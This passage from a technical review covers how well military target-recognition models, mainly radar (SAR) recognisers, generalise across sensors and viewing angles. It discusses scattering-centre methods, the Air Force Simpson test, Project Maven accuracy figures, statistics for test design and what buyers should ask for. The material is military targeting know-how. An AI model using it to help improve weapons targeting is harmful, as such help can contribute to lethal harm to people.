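Radar recognisers can use a physical description of the target instead of its pixels, or alongside them. Software estimates seven numbers for each scattering centre, including its strength, position and length, and the recogniser compares them with those of known vehicles. The description is compact and leaves out most of the speckle and background.

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf conclude that methods relying on scattering centres are unsuitable for tests in which the depression angle changes, because the centres depend strongly on that angle. Most other methods in their survey also lost accuracy. After training at 17 degrees, average accuracy on three MSTAR vehicles was 98 percent at 30 degrees but 76 percent at 45. The survey has little direct evidence against scattering centres, since it lists only one method that used them in this test. That method scored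 72 percent at 45 degrees, and it also used pixel brightness.

*Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) provides a broader comparison. Its network, KINN, represents a radar image s as a sum of the patterns that single reflectors would produce. These patterns form the columns of a matrix Φ, and z lists the reflectors' strengths. KINN estimates z in three steps, each of the form

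z ← shrink(z + tΦᴴ(s − Φz)),

where Φᴴ is the conjugate transpose of Φ and t is a learned step size. The term in the inner brackets is the part of the image that the current reflectors do not account for. The shrink operation reduces every strength by a learned amount and sets the weakest to zero, which leaves a few strong reflectors. KINN also adjusts Φ to the depression angle, and combines the reconstructed images with the original one before classifying the target.

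The table gives percent accuracy on MSTAR after training on half the usual images. PIHA, from *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition* (2023), uses physical information to determine which image features get more weight.

| Network | Uses scattering centres | Similar conditions | Changed depression angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | No | 97.7 | 47.2 |
| A-ConvNet | No | 92.5 | 62.8 |
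| MSNet | No | 97.4 | 65.8 |
| CA-MCNN | Yes | 94.3 | 54.2 |
| ESF | Yes | 93.8 | 55.2 |
| PIHA | Yes | 97.4 | 68.6 |
| KINN | Yes | 97.8 | 71.0 |

The two networks that did best when the angle changed use scattering centres together with the image. But adding scattering centres does not guarantee robustness, since CA-MCNN and ESF also use them and did worse than A-ConvNet, a small ordinary network. KINN still lost 27 points when the angle changed.

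More accurate estimates of the scattering centres barely helped when the depression angle changed. The study gave five older recognisers KINN's estimates in place of those from a standard algorithm. Under similar conditions this raised one network's accuracy by 12 points, but with a changed depression angle the effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.4. This fits the view that the main difficulty is that the centres change, rather than that they are measured inaccurately. KINN's estimates are faster to produce, taking about 0.1 seconds per image instead of more than a minute.

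The reason for KINN's lead is unclear. Adding the depression angle as an input raised its accuracy from 88.0 to 88.4 percent, and replacing the angle with random numbers gave 88.1 percent. These figures apparently come from the test under similar conditions, where the angle should matter least.

*SAR-GTR* represents a vehicle as a graph. Each of up to 40 scattering centres is a node, and the connection between nodes i and j has the weight

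wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where pᵢ and pⱼ are their positions and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The result does not depend on the order in which the software lists the centres. It does depend on which centres are visible and how far apart they appear. Layover moves a vehicle's roof relative to its wheels when the depression angle changes, so the weights change too.

On ATRNet-STAR, the graph alone was 92.2 percent accurate under matched conditions. After training at 15 degrees, it scored 56.4 percent at 30 degrees, 38.1 at 45 and 16.9 at 60. VGG16, an ordinary image network, scored 52.4, 33.4 and 14.1 at the same angles. The physics-based features gained only 3 to 5 points over VGG16, and ConvNeXt, pre-trained on photographs, did better than both at every angle.

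Yin and colleagues replace bright points with ten named parts of an aircraft, such as the nose, wing tips and engine inlets. Their network marks whether each part returns a clear echo and uses the aircraft's rigid shape to locate the parts that do not. It beat the next best method at estimating an aircraft's heading by 17 points at a tolerance of 1 degree and by 19 points at 5 degrees. A correct heading could help a recogniser choose the right views for comparison, but it does not identify the type of aircraft.

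### New radar views from old ones

Shaya found that accuracy depends on the gap to the nearest training angle, so accurate artificial images from missing angles should be valuable. Banas, Hill and colleagues, in *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, made such images by assuming that a vehicle consists of a few strong reflectors. Their method combines the radar data b from all available angles and finds the image x that minimises

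‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − b‖² ≤ ε.

Here A converts an image into the radar data it would produce, ε is a small allowed error, and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel strengths, which is low when most pixels are empty. The software then calculates the radar data that x would produce at a missing angle and forms a new image from that data.

The team started with 50 simulated images of each of ten MSTAR vehicles and generated 360 new views of each, one for every degree of azimuth. A network trained on the original images was 47.7 percent accurate on measured MSTAR images. Adding the new views raised this to 55.6 percent, and training on the new views first and then the originals raised it to 57.3 percent. Every version had about the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the gain.

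The method cannot add a reflector that none of the original angles revealed, because an extra reflector would increase ‖x‖₁ without improving the fit. In one example, the predicted image of a T-62 tank lacked several reflectors that appear in the correct image. Banas and colleagues suggest using the left-right symmetry of vehicles to fill in some of them. All their training images had the same depression angle, so the experiment does not show whether the method can fill a gap in depression angle. The combined data must also have consistent phase, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but much harder over several real flights.

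### Networks with built-in invariance

A network f is equivariant to a change T if

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

which means that changing the image x changes the features in a known way, T′. It is invariant if the features do not change at all. Ordinary convolutional layers are roughly equivariant to shifts, so a vehicle that moves 20 pixels to the right produces similar features 20 pixels further right. Designers can extend this to rotation by applying each filter at several angles, and to scale by applying it at several sizes. Taking the strongest response over all the angles or sizes then makes the output nearly invariant.

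Rotating images works well for a camera that points straight down, since a vehicle looks much the same whichever way it faces, apart from its shadow and the lighting. *A Survey on the Applications of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) warns that rotating or flipping radar images does not work as it does for photographs, because of shadows. A radar shadow always points away from the antenna, but a rotated image may show it pointing sideways. Turning a real vehicle also replaces many of its scattering centres, which rotating the image does not reproduce. MSGCN, a network in the *SAR-GTR* comparison, includes a graph component meant to capture features that do not change with rotation, yet it scored 92.3 percent under matched conditions and only 24.3 percent on new azimuths.

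Invariance can also remove useful information. A scale-invariant network cannot distinguish two lorries with the same proportions but different lengths, although a known GSD would separate them. In drone experiments by Wu and colleagues, removing altitude clues from a detector's features lowered its score on high-altitude images, which suggests the same risk.

### Giving the model the sensor's properties

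Sensor-agnostic models keep such evidence by taking the sensor's properties as an input. Most satellite models expect a fixed list of colour bands. A sensor-agnostic model instead processes each band separately and adds a code for its wavelength, for example

t_b = P(x_b) + e(λ_b),

where x_b is the image in band b, P extracts its features, λ_b is the wavelength and e turns the wavelength into a list of numbers. The model then combines however many bands the sensor has. GSD matters because a patch 16 pixels wide covers 4.8 m of ground at a GSD of 0.3 m and 160 m at 10 m.

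*Panopticon* (2025) uses both wavelength and GSD, and trains on images that differ in bands, date, sensor type and processing level. It was tested on 22 optical and radar datasets. For a fairer comparison, the paper retrains the first layer of single-sensor models so that they can accept the new bands. *Any-Optical-Model* (2025) handles different bands and extracts features from patches of several sizes. It reports significantly better results than earlier models when bands are missing, the sensor changes or the resolution varies. These are general Earth observation tests, and there seems to be no published test of either model on military vehicles.

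Wavelength and GSD describe only part of a sensor. Two cameras with the same values for both can differ in blur, noise, tone curve and gain control, but the model would receive the same description of each. A wavelength far from those in training is also a problem. A model trained only on reflected light could accept a long-wave thermal wavelength as input, but it would have had no training examples of how a warm engine looks in that band.

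## Military test results and reporting by operating condition

Most of the evidence so far comes from research datasets. Armed forces also test recognisers but publish very little about how a new sensor or viewing angle affects them. The best-known public example is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described in December 2021.

### The Simpson test

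Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Simpson's account of an experimental recogniser that performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The recogniser then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence implied 90 percent accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data.

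The sensor, the angle and the number of targets all changed together, so the test cannot show which of them caused the failure. The article calls this combined change "a subtle tweak". The number of targets alone might have caused the failure. A recogniser that had learned to report one missile per image might report only the clearest of four, and so find 25 percent of them, even if the new sensor and angle had no effect on it.

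*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a chapter of an ATR textbook, says that to isolate a cause, testers have to show that the failure occurs when the condition is present and does not occur when it is absent. Here that would take eight tests, one for each combination of two sensors, two angles, and one or several missiles. Retraining on vertical images from the second sensor would then show how much of the loss came from training mismatch. Simpson's explanation assumes that most of it did, which is plausible, but the account includes no score after retraining. It also gives no score for the original conditions, so the share of performance retained is unknown.

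Misplaced high confidence is a separate danger because an operator who sees a score of 90 percent has little reason to check the result. A rule that discards low-confidence detections would also probably have let most of these errors through.

### Other military evidence

A few accuracy figures are public for Project Maven, the main US programme for finding objects in military imagery. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, its first algorithm worked on video from ScanEagle drones and, a week after combat trials began, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Later figures are lower. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT* article on Maven in Ukraine cites a Bloomberg report that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers.

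Maven's 80 percent figure covers several kinds of object in video from one type of drone, while the 60 percent figure covers tanks in various types of imagery, so the drop does not show that Maven got worse. The snow figure is more informative because it describes the same task under a harder condition, in which Maven retained about 50 percent of its accuracy. The cause of this loss is unclear without a figure for soldiers looking at the same snowy images. If they also did much worse, the snow had probably hidden the tanks, whereas if they still scored about 84 percent, the detail was there and Maven's recognition was at fault. The Bloomberg report dates from 2024, so these figures do not measure current models.

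In 2026, Air Force Times quoted Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate of the effect of a change in the target rather than the sensor.

I-Connect007 describes a US flight test in which an AI agent flew the X-62, an experimental fighter, using data from an operational sensor. The agent intercepted a live target 27 times in eight flights. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true success rate could be only 90 percent. The total also does not show how performance varied with range or angle.

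No armed force seems to have published a field test that changes only the sensor or only the viewing angle and reports the scores before and after. Secrecy is one likely reason. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, warns that even a public request for proposals can reveal gaps in US capabilities. A table of the conditions under which a recogniser fails would also show an enemy how to avoid being recognised. Detailed results may therefore exist in classified reports.

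### Accuracy for a particular mission

Conditional reporting gives performance separately for each operating condition instead of as one average. A user can then calculate the accuracy to expect on a particular mission:

A_mission = Σ wᵢaᵢ,

where aᵢ is the accuracy under condition i and wᵢ is the share of the mission's looks at targets that take place under that condition.

After training at 15 degrees, ConvNeXt scored 63.2 percent on ATRNet-STAR at 30 degrees, 45.1 percent at 45 degrees and 21.3 percent at 60 degrees. The table applies these scores to three missions.

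| Looks at 30° | Looks at 45° | Looks at 60° | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 28% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 57% |

A report that gave only the average of 43 percent would mislead users on the other two missions, because the average is about 15 points too high for one and about 15 points too low for the other.

The mix of conditions can also change which recogniser is better. Shaya's network trained at 30 degrees scored 58.5 percent when tested at 15 degrees and 30.0 percent at 60 degrees. The network trained at 45 degrees scored 47.4 and 41.6 percent. Their averages over the two angles are almost equal, at 44.3 and 44.5 percent. But on a mission with 80 percent of its looks at 15 degrees and the rest at 60, the first network would score 53 percent and the second 46. With the proportions reversed, the first would score 36 percent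 and the second 43.

The mix of target types also matters. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that overall accuracy is representative only if the test contains target types in the proportions of interest. If a test has equal numbers of tanks and lorries but most targets in the mission will be lorries, the tester should reweight the scores for the two types to match.

These calculations predict mission performance only if the images in each group otherwise resemble those of the mission. The chapter lists what tests tend to leave out, including aircraft vibration, dead insects on the window in front of an infrared sensor, and an enemy that changes its tactics. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, adds that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and advises programme offices to develop the measures with testers and operators.

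### The cost of covering every condition

Separate scores require far more data than an average. Suppose a test covers five look angles, four GSD bands, three compression levels, two sensors and 12 aspects of the target. That makes

5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 12 = 1,440

combinations, or cells. With 100 images in each, the test needs 144,000 images for a single type of target. The 95 percent margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n independent images is about

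1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 90 percent accuracy and 100 images, this is about 6 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

If the true accuracy were 90 percent in every cell, about three of the 1,440 cells would score 80 percent or lower by chance. Testers should therefore retest any low-scoring cell before concluding that the recogniser is weak there.

The margin of error is also wider when images resemble one another, as consecutive frames of one vehicle do. If each pass over a target supplies m images and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n images carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 images per pass and a correlation of 0.5, 100 images carry less information than ten independent ones, and the margin grows from 6 points to about 19. Adding passes would narrow it much more than adding frames from the same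 pass.

According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, collecting data is often the main cost of developing a recogniser. Expenses may include flight hours, a test range, foreign military vehicles and their drivers. Not every combination of test conditions needs its own flight, because software can compress one recording at three levels, one aircraft can carry both sensors, and a vehicle that drives in a circle shows all its sides. This leaves 20 combinations of look angle and ground sample distance (GSD) to fly.

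False alarm rates can be even harder to measure than accuracy. The chapter estimates that to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to label the targets in an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which it describes as infeasible.

### Sampling and interpolation

Estimating average accuracy over a mission takes much less data than estimating accuracy separately for every operating condition. A random sample of 1,000 independent images, with conditions in the same proportions as in the mission, can measure an accuracy of 90 percent to within about 2 percentage points. But a condition that makes up 0.5 percent of the mission would appear only about five times in that sample. If that condition matters, testers can collect extra images of it and weight its results by its share of the mission when they compute the average.

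Combinatorial testing chooses cells so that every pair of settings occurs at least once, which takes only 60 of the 1,440 cells in the example. Every GSD band then occurs with every compression level, so the test could reveal that heavy compression does the most harm to small targets. It can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined. Sixty cells are also too few to estimate every paired effect, because a statistical model that includes them all has 167 coefficients.

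Interpolation estimates the accuracy in untested cells from the results in neighbouring ones. For ConvNeXt on ATRNet-STAR, the average of the scores at 30 and 60 degrees is 42 percent, close to the 45 percent measured at 45 degrees. The same method fails for Shaya's network trained at 60 degrees, where it predicts 61 percent at 45 degrees but the measured accuracy was 50 percent. Accuracy falls steeply just outside the training angle, so tests should be closest together there. How steeply it falls within the first 15 degrees is unknown, because ATRNet-STAR has no angles in between.

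The Department of Defense's guidebook cautions about interpolation for learned models in general. The usual methods rely on performance changing smoothly between test points, so they tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is. Aircraft testers know from physics that behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, but no comparable theory predicts where a neural network will fail.

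The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A designed set of tests can measure the average. Testers search for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test. Existing tools for automating this search need a trustworthy simulation, which may be hard to obtain for a new sensor. Testers should also keep failures found this way out of the average, because those tests were chosen to find failures.

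### The AVU-Card

Angelidis and colleagues propose a standard one-page form, the AVU-Card, for benchmarks in aerial video understanding. They fill it in for AirCopBench, a set of questions about images from two to six cooperating drones.

| What the card records | AirCopBench |
|---|---|
| 1. Scores for each skill, relative to chance and to people | Six skills |
| 2. Chance and human scores | Given for each task, but with few details of the human test |
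| 3. Scores without images, with one frame and with shuffled frames | None |
| 4. Variation between runs | None |
| 5. Altitude, GSD and viewing angle | Not given for each item |
| 6. Inputs to the model, including flight data | Still images without flight data |
| 7. Time scales | Single moments |
| 8. Whether answers rest on the right evidence | Not tested |
| 9. Transfer to other settings | Simulated to real images, but no live operation |
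| 10. Whether the task identifies people | No |

The first field uses a human-normalised score,

min(1, (s − r) / (h − r)),

where s is the model's score, r is the score from guessing and h is the human score. If guessing would score close to zero, Maven's 60 percent against the soldiers' 84 gives about 0.71.

Gaps like those in the table are common. Angelidis and colleagues checked 20 aerial question-answering and navigation benchmarks and found that none reported variation between runs. They ask benchmark builders to supply flight data with every clip and to report results by altitude, GSD and object size.

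For target recognition, the card would need new fields for compression, false alarms and the conditions of the training images. Its fifth field records which conditions a benchmark covers, but a buyer also needs the score under each condition.

Shaya's proposals for radar fill some of these gaps. Under them, researchers would report the difference between each test angle and the nearest training angle, and whether the amount of training data was the same in each comparison. They would also report accuracy with only the vehicle visible and with only the background visible, which would take two extra training runs per test.

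### Test guidance

According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, US guidance consists of manuals, which set the requirements, and guidebooks, which describe how to meet them.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which takes place under realistic conditions of use. It requires an independent test set that shares no images with the training data and is withheld from the developers. This set should include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Test plans have to include a data card, which describes where the data came from and how the developer processed them, and a model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. They also have to identify which measures need to be evaluated again after system changes, such as new sensors. Each test agency decides how much testing is enough.

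*Definitions and Performance Measures* gives training on night images and testing on day images as a typical unfair test, because developers competing for a contract should know which conditions to expect. The manual addresses field use, where a recogniser will meet conditions that nobody announced. A buyer can test for both by telling all competitors which conditions most of the test will cover, withholding the images, and scoring a smaller set of unannounced conditions separately.

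Guidance on developmental testing, which takes place while a system is being built, is less settled. The Department of Defense web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* refers readers to guidebooks because formally approved policy is not yet available. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, also recommends that weapon-test policy require repeated testing and involve testers in acquisition strategies. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

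*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum that orders the department to adopt AI at wartime speed, which may leave testers less time for this work. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a general directive on dependable AI, in November 2024.

### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer who wants to know whether a recogniser will survive a change of sensor, altitude or angle should ask the seller for:

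- the accuracy, false alarm rate, number of independent passes and margin of error under each condition, with untested conditions marked as such;
- the sensors, angles, GSDs and compression settings in the training images, listed separately for each type of target;
- the average confidence beside the accuracy under each condition, which would have exposed the problem in the Simpson test;
- the results of changing one condition at a time, and of retraining under the new condition;
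- the scores of human analysts on the same images;
- the right to use the training data and the model for later tests.

The last item needs explicit wording in the contract. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that standard clauses on "data" may not cover training and test images, and that clauses on "software" may not cover the trained model. If the contract doesn't cover both, a unit that fits a new camera might be unable to find out which images the old model was trained on, or to retrain it.

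The buyer should run the final test on images the seller has never had. Whole flights and sites should be new, not just individual frames.

The list of training conditions is also useful after the purchase. Shaya suggests that the system compare the angle of each new image with the nearest training angle for every type of target it is considering, and pass the image to an analyst when the difference is large. This check requires only flight data and the list. A unit could use the scores for each condition to set the limit, for example at the difference where accuracy falls below what the mission requires.
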